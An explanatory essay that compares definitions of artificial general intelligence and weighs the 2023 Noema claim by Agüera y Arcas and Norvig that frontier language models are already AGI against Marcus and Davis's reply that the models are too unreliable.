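# Has AI already reached general intelligence? The 2023 claim, the objections and the evidence

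## What artificial general intelligence meant before October 2023

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with broad cognitive ability comparable to a person's. Narrow AI does only one kind of thing, such as playing chess. For most of the term's history, people discussed AGI as something in the future. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, formerly a director of research there, claimed in the magazine Noema that large language models like those behind ChatGPT were already AGI. In a reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of shifting the goalposts. Whether they did depends on what AGI meant before 2023, when the term had at least four meanings.

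### How the language models work

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict text. Engineers split an enormous amount of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount about how arguments and programs usually go, because all of these help with prediction.

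At that stage the network only continues text. If a user types a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. So developers train it again on examples of instructions with good answers. Usually they then have people compare pairs of answers, and train the network towards the kind people prefer. The tuned model can often do a task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, with no further change to its numbers. This ability is called in-context learning, and much of the 2023 claim depends on it.

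Reasoning models arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, about a year after the dispute began. To train one, developers give a language model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They let the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and reinforce the steps that lead to correct answers. Marcus and Davis were writing about earlier models. Their list of things those models could not do reliably included counting, multiplying five-digit numbers and following the rules of chess, and each item needs checking again on newer systems.

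They also complained that the models could not obey the rule "don't make stuff up" when writing a biography. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and the way models are trained helps explain why they occur. If a user asks for the life of a minor scientist whom the training text hardly mentions, the model still has to produce a next word after "she studied at", and a plausible university fits the sentence as well as the true one.

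Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score means less if the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Researchers call this contamination, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because the training sets are so large. Marcus and Davis raised this concern about GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, because they could not know how many law school exams it had trained on. In the 2026 essay *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus go further and charge that developers increasingly train on the benchmarks themselves or on artificial data that closely resembles them. That is plausible given the money at stake, but the essay gives no estimate of how much of any score this would explain.

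### Legg and Hutter's measure, and Goertzel's phrase

The most exact older definition is mathematical. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to any system, whatever its senses or hardware. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they reduced some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

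To turn this into mathematics they treat everything as an exchange of signals. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins turn out to be heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The measure itself is:

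$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$, the number the formula yields.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over chance.
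- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has no such program.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\sum$ means that one adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments.

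So an agent scores well by doing well in very many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. It gets plenty of reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. They rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess.

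Legg and Hutter's paper is about "machine intelligence" and doesn't mention AGI by name, but *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) reports that they meant their definition as a basis for any test of AGI. It would be hard to use that way because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can work out the score of any real system. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they offer a definition and no practical test. The scale also has no pass mark. It runs from agents that act at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent that would do as well as possible but that no computer could run. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on it, and they wonder whether a human would score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

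Both camps appeal to the original meaning of the term. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the 2007 definition as having "robustness and generalization at its core". The definition certainly includes generalization. Robustness is harder to find in it, because $V$ is an average, so the formula penalises unreliability only in proportion to the reward lost. An agent that earns the full reward nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time still scores 90% of the maximum for that environment, and an agent that fails completely in one environment loses at most that environment's weight.

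Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to establish the term AGI, used a slightly different wording: the "ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments". *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) quotes this phrase from a 2012 work and describes it as having a more practical, real-world emphasis. The focus on complexity differs from Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour simple cases. But the phrase does not specify how complex the goals must be or how often the machine must achieve them, and it does not mention people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2014 text by Goertzel, which they interpret as valuing open-ended learning above performance on predefined tasks. That view would count against claims of AGI based on benchmarks alone, but this summary of it comes from one side of the debate.

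### Marcus's five tests

People enter the definition with Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, an open letter of 31 May 2022. Musk had just said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, and a bet needs terms. He took AGI to mean a "flexible and general" intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as the human kind, and he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

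- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and where they conflict;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or from talks with a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries;
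- take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a symbolic form that allows formal verification.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the five. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not be general. Musk did not answer in the following week, but other people matched the stake and brought it to $500,000.

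Marcus says he ordered the tests from the easiest for most humans to those that need a high degree of expertise, so the standard of comparison changes along the list. Nearly anyone can follow a film, but very few people can write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and most could not formalise a proof. A machine could therefore match an ordinary person at everything that person does and still fail the last two tests. It could also fail the third if it had no arms. Marcus insists on reliability but sets no required success rate for any of the five tests.

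In their 2023 reply, Marcus and Davis call these "the classical criteria for AGI", though the list was then only seventeen months old, and say that Marcus drew them up in consultation with Goertzel and Legg, two of the people who coined the term. The letter itself records less consultation than that. Marcus writes in a note that Legg "was happy with my definition", and Goertzel appears only as the editor of the book for which Legg came up with the term. Legg's approval still carries some weight, but it was for the one-sentence definition, and the letter doesn't record his view of the five tests or the rule of three.

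### The economic definition in OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter contains the most commercially influential definition of AGI. Published in April 2018 (The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*, 2018), it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI more loosely as systems "generally smarter than humans".

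The charter defines artificial general intelligence by economic results. A system could therefore meet the definition without resembling a human mind in any way, or understand every film ever made and still not meet it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues count economic definitions among recent attempts to weaken the term. That seems unfair to the charter, whose definition is older than the models in dispute and is demanding, because a machine that only equals people at most work does not meet it. The definition's main problem is vagueness, since "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean the average worker in a job or the best one.

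| Definition | Breadth | Level of performance | Reliability | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | A scale with no pass mark | Enters only through average reward | No one |
| Goertzel, as quoted in *Open Ended Intelligence* | Complex goals in complex environments | Not stated | Not stated | No one |
| Marcus, 2022 | "Flexible and general"; three of five varied tests | Human or beyond | Human or beyond, as an explicit condition | People in general, experts for the hardest tests |
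| OpenAI, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Not stated | "Humans", not specified further |

Only Marcus makes reliability a condition in its own right. It is also where he and Davis pressed hardest in 2023.

### An old forecast and a joke

Sceptics can cite past failed predictions about AI. The best known appears in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, promised a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Nobody had built such a machine by 1978, when the eight years ended.

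Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the sources of many early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, found two histories of the field that report a written denial, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists behind the robot, also said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach made other factual errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so the quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky thought. Better evidence is a sentence that Minsky published under his own name in 1967, which Muehlhauser also quotes, predicting that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". That prediction also failed, on any ordinary reading of "generation". His colleagues were less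 united than is often supposed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected intelligence at the adult human level within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

By September 2023 there was talk that AGI had already arrived. On 18 September an account under the name Jimmy Apples posted that AGI "has been achieved internally", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*. On 26 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the phrase on a Reddit forum devoted to the singularity. *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023) called this his first comment on the site in seven years. OpenAI had just announced that ChatGPT would be able to see, hear and speak. Altman soon edited the post to add that he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT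 boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*. He offered no evidence and named no system, so the remark has no bearing on whether AGI existed. The Noema essay, published the next month, made the claim seriously.

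## The 2023 argument that general intelligence had arrived

In March 2023, seven months before the Noema essay, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft made a more cautious claim about a single model. Their 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so the team had an interest in the model's success, but it had also had access to the model for months before the public did.

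### Microsoft's experiments with GPT-4

Bubeck saw little value in testing GPT-4 on existing benchmarks, because it might have been trained on all of them. He explained in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that Google had hidden a code in one large set of tests to show whether a model had been trained on them, and that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. His team therefore tried to invent tasks that nobody would have put online.

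A drawing of a unicorn convinced him. He asked GPT-4 for it in TikZ, a language for producing figures in mathematical papers, so the model had to write a program to draw the animal. The result was abstract, but it had a horn and a tail. The researchers then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked for a unicorn again, and GPT-4 restored the horn, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2023. The second test is more informative than the first because a model could in principle have copied a finished drawing, but to repair a damaged one it has to work out which part is missing and where that part belongs.

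The team also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows and resting the laptop on them. It wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. It passed mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the website on the Amazon one. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. GPT-4 would not remember events from one day to the next, which interviewers assume any candidate can do.

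He was frank about other failures too. The team gave GPT-4 a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which comes to 588, and asked it to change one digit so that the result changed in a specified way. If the target is 591, a person tries one digit after another until changing the first 7 to an 8 works. GPT-4 picked a digit without trying any, got it wrong, and then made further mistakes defending its answer. When the team asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3.

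The paper's definition of AGI, quoted in Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), includes "reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience", all at human level or above. GPT-4 did not meet this definition, because it could not plan its way through the digit problem and forgot every conversation once it ended. Bubeck and his colleagues called it "a significant step towards AGI" and an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of such a system, not AGI itself. Marcus, in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*, objected that the same could be said of a calculator or Siri. The wording could cover almost anything, although GPT-4 could do things a calculator cannot, such as draw the unicorn.

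A more serious weakness was that the evidence was hard to verify. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the team admitted in its introduction to a "subjective and informal" approach. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI had released a different version of the model, which Microsoft described as less powerful. A single striking answer shows that GPT-4 could do something once, but not how often it would. Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, told the newspaper that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

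In the interview, Bubeck accepted his host's distinction between "agi" in lowercase and "AGI" in capitals. He thought GPT-4 qualified as lowercase agi because it could discuss any topic, reason about it and use tools. In his view, it would still need a lasting memory and the ability to learn new concepts to qualify as AGI in capitals.

### The argument in steps

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, dropped the reservation. They were writing about a whole class of systems, the "frontier models" behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude. Theirs is a magazine essay without numbered steps, but at its strongest the argument goes like this:

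1. An intelligence is narrow if it can do only the tasks that its engineers chose in advance. It is general if it can also take on tasks that they never thought of.
2. Every earlier AI system was narrow in this sense, however well it performed.
3. Frontier models take on tasks that their developers never thought of, on almost any topic and in many languages, once a user describes the task or gives some examples.
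4. They perform these tasks competently.
5. The first machine of a general kind can be slow, faulty and awkward to use and still belong to that kind.
6. Therefore the frontier models of 2023 are AGI: its first examples, and flawed ones.

The argument opens with a definition of general intelligence whose only standard of quality is that the models be competent. Marcus's earlier definition required human reliability, so a reader who accepts this one has already conceded a good deal.

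Agüera y Arcas and Norvig state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. Their title announces that AGI is here. Their first sentence makes the smaller claim that "the most important parts" of it already exist, and they later describe general intelligence as a "multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which fits badly with a title that amounts to "yes". They also say that there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems and that general intelligence is continuous. These claims can be reconciled if there is one real break, where a system stops depending on a fixed list of tasks, and only differences of degree after that. Agüera y Arcas seems to have moved towards such a view. In *AI Is Evolving*, a 2025 essay, he and Manyika doubt that AGI has any threshold, and add that if it has one, "we may have already crossed it".

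### Narrow systems and general ones

Their examples of narrow intelligence cover several decades. MYCIN, which Ted Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, but could not answer questions about a broken leg. Deep Blue only played chess. Later systems such as AlexNet, which classified images, and AlphaGo, which played Go, learned from data instead of following rules people had written, but each still did only one task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count even a system trained on many tasks as narrow, because engineers chose those tasks.

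Against these they set five ways in which frontier models are general:

- **Topics.** The models learn from hundreds of gigabytes of text, which cover anything that people have written about online.
- **Tasks.** They answer questions, summarise, translate, tell stories, transcribe speech, handle customer support and call on other software to take actions.
- **Modalities.** The most popular ones work with text and images, some also with sound and video, and a few with a robot's sensors and motors. "In principle", they could handle any known sense or form of movement, because engineers can convert the signals into a form that the network accepts.
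- **Languages.** They converse in dozens of languages and translate even between pairs for which the training data contain no translations. Many can also turn ordinary language into computer code.
- **Instructability.** They can take up a new task from the prompt alone, by in-context learning.

Much of this list would also describe a very large bundle of narrow skills. An encyclopedia covers a vast range of topics too, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not count a system as general just because it was trained for many tasks, so a longer list of abilities is not enough. Translating between language pairs without examples is more impressive, since the model has to go beyond what it has seen. But only instructability means that a model is not limited to a fixed list of tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recognise this when they call in-context learning "an especially meaningful meta-task", because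 it extends what a model can do from anything in the training data to "anything that can be described". If in-context learning does not do this, the case for a break between narrow and general AI fails.

They answer the objection that the models have too many faults by comparing them with ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945. Unlike the Differential Analyzer, an older calculating machine, ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops and choose between them according to conditions. Today's computers far exceed ENIAC in speed, memory, reliability and ease of use, yet people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Norvig later wrote on LinkedIn, in a post reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig*, that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", much as powered flight arrived at Kitty Hawk in 1903. In a podcast interview, Info-Tech's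 *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, he agreed that the machines were flawed "in many, many, many ways" and dated the change from specific programs to general ones to about 2022.

The comparison supports the point about faults well, but it is much weaker as evidence that the models are general. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any computation given the right instructions, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika call ENIAC the first real machine of that type. Mathematicians could therefore say exactly what such a computer was general at, but nobody has an equally exact account for ChatGPT. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention that a neural network can learn to approximate any function that a computer can compute. But such results concern what some network could do with enough size and data, and they don't show what training has produced in a particular product.

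The writer Robin Sloan repeated the argument from generality almost unchanged in January 2026: "The key word in Artificial General Intelligence is General" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his view, language models are unlike every AI before them because earlier landmark systems, from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold, all had a particular purpose.

### A task that exists only in the prompt

One of their examples of a novel task is a word game. They define "equiantonyms" as pairs of words that are opposites and have the same number of letters, then prompt the model for examples. They presumably invented the word, in which case it could not have been in the training data of any model of the time.

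To answer, a model has to apply the definition in the prompt and find opposites with the same number of letters. Wet and dry qualify, as do love and hate. Hot and cold meet only half of the definition, because they are opposites but have three and four letters. The length requirement is harder for a language model than it looks to a person, because the network receives tokens rather than individual letters.

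With older methods, an engineer would have gathered thousands of word pairs, labelled each as right or wrong, and trained a program that could do only that task. A frontier model needs only a one-sentence instruction. If the user changes the rule to ask for opposites that begin with the same letter, such as friend and foe, nobody has to collect new data. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this zero-shot learning because the prompt only describes the task. In few-shot learning, the prompt also includes some solved examples.

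In a more practical example, Bubeck reported that GPT-4 could correctly use a made-up tool to solve a problem if the tool's commands were described in ordinary language. He also offered some evidence on why very broad training might produce such flexibility. He described two networks, one trained only on systems of linear equations and the other on the same equations plus Wikipedia. Both could solve systems with three unknowns, like those in their training, but only the second could solve systems with four or five. Bubeck did not think the second network had simply read the right encyclopedia article. He guessed that varied data force a network to find more general principles. He gave no scores in the interview, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

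The equiantonym example is weak evidence that models can do novel tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig print the question but no model's answer, so the example illustrates a novel task but doesn't show that any model could do it. The task is also new only as a combination, since opposites and word lengths are both common in the training text. It can still count as novel, because people learn most new games by recombining what they already know. But "novel tasks they were not trained for" then covers anything from a small twist on familiar material to a problem unlike anything in the training text, and the word game is near the easy end of that range.

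Agüera y Arcas and Manyika accept that what a model learns in this way lasts only as long as it stays in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take in at once. A user who opens a new conversation must explain equiantonyms again, and this was Bubeck's reason for withholding the capital letters. In *Position*, a proposal by Google DeepMind researchers for sorting AI systems into levels, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) count the ability to learn new tasks among the prerequisites of generality. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not discuss whether learning that ends with the conversation should satisfy such a requirement, and they write as if learning within the prompt were enough.

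### What the claim about information tasks covers

In their essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that frontier models can "perform competently at pretty much any information task that can be done by ...", as long as the task "can be posed and answered using natural language, and has quantifiable performance". Marcus and Davis wrote that this sentence made their "jaw drop", though nearly every phrase in it limits the claim.

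Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "competently" to mean something less than mastery, but they don't define a standard, so whether their claim is true depends heavily on the standard a reader applies. Morris and colleagues call a system "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. In September 2023 they judged that the leading models met this standard for short essays and simple programs, but fell below it on most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depends on getting facts right. They agree with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial, but argue that performance must be measured too, because a model that can write code but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough across its range.

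"Pretty much any" allows for exceptions, so two or three tasks that the models cannot do would not refute the claim. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do not say how many failures would refute it, or how ordinary the failed tasks would have to be.

Restricting the claim to what "can be done by humans" leaves it unclear whether research counts. No person can yet prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim would not require a model to do it. But people do prove new theorems, and Bubeck said GPT-4 had not yet done that. It is also unclear which humans the phrase refers to. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika complained in 2025 that people had "quietly switched" from comparing AI with anyone to comparing it with everyone. They admit that a human expert still does better than the model in nearly any field, but point out that no single person has skills as broad. That is a good answer to a critic who expects one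 machine to match both the best lawyer and the best chemist. It does not address the models' lack of skills that most adults have, such as simple arithmetic in 2023.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig require that people can pose and answer the task in natural language, which excludes cooking, driving, playing the violin and most of what a nurse does at a bedside. They note that manual labour remained a major challenge even for the most sophisticated AI. More oddly, the requirement also excludes much of what they list under modalities, since nobody can pose a question about a photograph in words alone. Read strictly, it would even exclude programming, because the answer is code, but they can't have meant that, as they include code in their account of languages. Of Marcus's five tests from 2022, the requirement clearly excludes the cook in the unfamiliar kitchen and probably the film, but allows answering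 questions about a novel.

"Quantifiable performance" excludes tasks that nobody knows how to score, such as writing a letter to a grieving friend. Bubeck gave the example of a film review. Evaluators usually compare a model's review with reviews that people wrote, but it can differ from all of those and be better. He thought writing was one of GPT-4's most astounding abilities, but such writing cannot count as evidence for the Noema claim unless somebody finds a way to measure it. Morris and colleagues similarly worry that tests that are easy to automate or quantify may miss the skills that people would value in an AGI.

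Even so, the claim still covers a great deal. Writing a short biography of a real person meets every condition, because people do it, the request and the answer are both in words, and a reader can count the false statements. Playing chess with written moves comes close, if chess notation counts as language. When people shorten the claim to "any human information task", they drop the allowance for exceptions, the modest standard of competence, and the conditions about language and measurement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not assert this shorter version, which is far easier to refute.

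### What Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig began with the faults of frontier models, which invent scholarly citations and court cases, repeat biases from their training data and make simple mistakes in arithmetic. The models' fluency also makes them seem more capable than they are, because people assume that a grammatical answer comes from something intelligent. The pair call this the Chauncey Gardiner effect, after the hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes seriously because he looks like someone they should take seriously.

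The concession about exams matters most for the argument. When someone passes a well-made law exam, we assume they can also answer related questions that weren't on it. But developers often tune a model to the exact types of question in the exam, so the same mark is weaker evidence of what else the model can do. The models of 2023 could pass the qualifying exams for law and medicine but were "of course not fully qualified" to practise either.

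But questions of law and medicine are clearly information tasks, and exam marks were among the few public measures of how well the models answered them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discount those marks but report no model's score on any test, including HELM, a Stanford test suite that they mention as an example of better work. They describe the models' breadth in some detail but mostly just assert that the models are competent.

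Their general answer to complaints about faults is that fixing every flaw would mean building an artificial superintelligence. That may well be true, but it overlooks the possibility of fixing only some flaws, since an accountant can add up a column of figures correctly without being superintelligent.

Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, had proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into a million dollars online, which would involve researching a market, designing a product, dealing with a manufacturer and running the sales. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree with him that models could already do each of these things "in principle". They expect models that can "reliably plan and carry out the whole operation" to be "likely imminent", also conceding that such models did not yet exist in October 2023.

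### Why others would not say AGI

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig then offer four explanations for why most commentators were reluctant to agree with them. One is healthy scepticism about the metrics, which they share.

The next is commitment to a rival theory of AI. For decades many researchers believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by the rules of logic, an idea that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon called the physical symbol system hypothesis. The systems built on it turned out brittle. Words like "chair" and "red" have no exact boundaries, and few inferences always hold. We can't infer that a red chair isn't blue, for example, because it may be both. The linguist Noam Chomsky finds "ineradicable defects" in language models, and Marcus thinks that robust AI needs machinery for handling symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote both and answer that neural networks can learn symbolic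 representations in training.

They also blame a wish to keep something special for humans, or at least for living things. They connect this wish to the view that a general intelligence would have to be conscious. They reply that nobody knows how to measure consciousness in a machine, and that no discovery about it would change how well the machine does a task. Their last explanation is economic fear. They suggest that the public might have greeted AGI quite differently in 1956, when Americans were mostly optimistic about technology. Now that the rich are getting richer and the poor poorer, they argue, people who worry about who will profit from AI find it easier to deny that AI is intelligent.

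These explanations of why experts deny the claim are not evidence that the models are general. Chomsky's reasons for rejecting language models, for example, have no effect on how many mistakes ChatGPT makes in arithmetic. The explanations could still matter to someone who cannot test the models. That person may reasonably take it as a bad sign that most experts deny the claim, but it would be less of a bad sign if the experts' reasons were unrelated to how the models perform. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would then have to show that these are the experts' reasons. They quote Chomsky and Marcus to show commitment to rival theories, but they quote no critic to show human exceptionalism. Their only evidence of economic fear is the slogan that AI is "neither artificial nor intelligent", in which they find it hard not to hear insecurity. Readers could just as easily explain the essay by its authors'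 motives, since Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, which made Bard, but that would not be an argument against the essay either.

Their distinction between two types of criticism is more useful. A prescriptive critic holds that an AGI must pass the test and also be built in a certain way, for example with explicit symbols. An empirical critic predicts that a machine without explicit symbols will not pass. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive criticism because they think the test should be sufficient, and if it isn't, one should amend it. They welcome empirical criticism because it can guide research, but a system that passes a well-constructed test refutes it. The first principle of Morris and colleagues is likewise to define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of the process behind it.

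If a model passes an exam because its developers tuned it to the questions, a critic who then asks for a harder exam is doing what the 2023 essay recommends, though the essay doesn't mention this consequence. In their 2025 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika complain that "we just keep shifting the goalposts", and they believe that an AI researcher from 2002 who could talk to a current model would declare without hesitation that AGI was here. They may be right, but the Chauncey Gardiner effect is a reason to be wary of judgements based on conversation.

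The distinction also leaves out the most straightforward criticism, which is that the models do not perform well enough. Someone can reach this conclusion by watching the models work, even if they accept that only performance counts and have no view about symbols or consciousness. Marcus does have a rival theory, but when he and Davis replied to the essay, they put the most emphasis on ordinary tasks that the models could not do reliably.

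## The reply that the models are too unreliable

Marcus and Davis replied about a week after the Noema essay appeared. They found it interesting that a network trained to predict the next token could do many language tasks fairly well, but they saw "zero justification" for calling this general intelligence. Most of their case is about how often the models failed.

### Marcus and Davis's case

Marcus and Davis first argue that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay lowered the bar for general intelligence. The models hardly met the criteria Marcus set out in 2022, mainly because those criteria require reliability. Marcus and Davis also asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and therefore a colleague of Agüera y Arcas at Google, whether he accepted the essay's argument. They report that Legg answered diplomatically and with some optimism, but clearly agreed that the essay had lowered the bar.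 The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, they say, was also rather diplomatic, but at least as annoyed as they were by the essay's condescension towards doubters. Annoyance at the essay's tone is not evidence against its argument. Legg's agreement counts for more because he helped coin the term "artificial general intelligence".

Legg thought the essay asked too little, but his bar was still lower than theirs. In a separate post that autumn, Marcus quoted him as defining AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and complained that this was like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

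The core of the reply is a list of failures. According to Marcus and Davis, the models of 2023 could not count or multiply five-digit numbers. Nor could they reliably follow the rules of chess or generalise kinship relations, such as working out that if Ann is Tom's mother, then Tom is Ann's son. The training text presumably explains all of these skills, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the reason. Marcus and Davis then name six kinds of task that need only language and that, in their view, no existing AI could do competently:

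- answering questions;
- writing factual prose;
- summarising;
- examining whether a claim is true;
- cross-examining a hostile witness in court;
- reading and understanding a full-length book.

If Marcus and Davis were right about all six tasks, the Noema claim would be seriously weakened, because answering questions and summarising are a large part of what people do with chatbots. But they give no scores for any of the six. Cross-examination is also a poor example, since most adults could not do it competently either and it is unclear how to measure it. Multiplication is a much better example because a reader can check it in seconds. Marcus and Davis add that a nine-year-old they know does it better than a language model.

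Marcus and Davis also reject the essay's statement that the "most important parts" of AGI already exist. They argue that nobody can say which parts matter most, because nobody has built AGI. It might depend on planning with a detailed model of the world that the system keeps up to date. They cite work by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati showing that language models plan poorly, and they take hallucinations as a sign that language models are also bad at maintaining such a model of the world. The objection is sound, but it also means that nobody can know that the missing parts are the most important ones. Marcus and Davis accordingly claim only that further fundamental advances are likely to be necessary.

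A tool can also have many uses without being intelligent. Engineers developed GPUs, the chips now used to train neural networks, for video games and other graphics, and the web began as a way to share scientific papers. Both turned out to have many other uses, and nobody calls either one AGI. This is a good answer to the essay's long list of topics and tasks, but a weak one to its point about in-context learning. Someone has to write a program before a GPU can do a new task, whereas the user of a language model only has to describe the task.

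Finally, Marcus and Davis argue that practitioners would use language models for everything if the models were AGI. In 2023 the best systems for robotics, planning, game playing and many scientific applications made little or no use of the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence than they suggest. People are generally intelligent, but engineers still prefer a calculator for sums because it is cheaper and more accurate.

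### What a counterexample proves

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models perform "competently" at "pretty much any" information task. A single multiplication error would refute the claim that a model always multiplies correctly, but how much it counts against their claim depends on what they meant. They can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading of the claim | Failures that refute it | Failures that do not |
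|---|---|---|
| Breadth: acceptable work on most kinds of task | Many ordinary kinds of task at which acceptable answers are rare | A few kinds of task the models can't do, or occasional bad answers at the rest |
| Reliability: acceptable work on nearly every attempt | Many ordinary kinds of task at which, say, one attempt in ten goes wrong | A striking mistake with no count of the successes around it |
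| Skill: work as good as that of a person skilled at the task | Many kinds of task at which skilled people do clearly better under the same conditions | Mistakes that skilled people make about as often |

All three readings allow for the exceptions implied by "pretty much any", but they differ in how easily a task counts as an exception. A model that writes a usable summary four times out of five meets the standard for breadth but not for reliability.

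Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede the models' faults in their opening paragraph, so they can hardly have meant that the models do acceptable work nearly every time. Their essay is best read as a claim about breadth. Marcus and Davis mostly attack reliability, a word they use repeatedly, and to that extent both sides could have been right about the models of 2023. But Marcus and Davis's reading was fair, because "competently" normally implies some reliability, and nobody would describe a bookkeeper who got one sum in five wrong as competent.

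The skill reading is the hardest to test because it needs a human baseline, such as skilled adults' scores on the same task. The only human baseline for multiplication in Marcus and Davis's reply is the nine-year-old.

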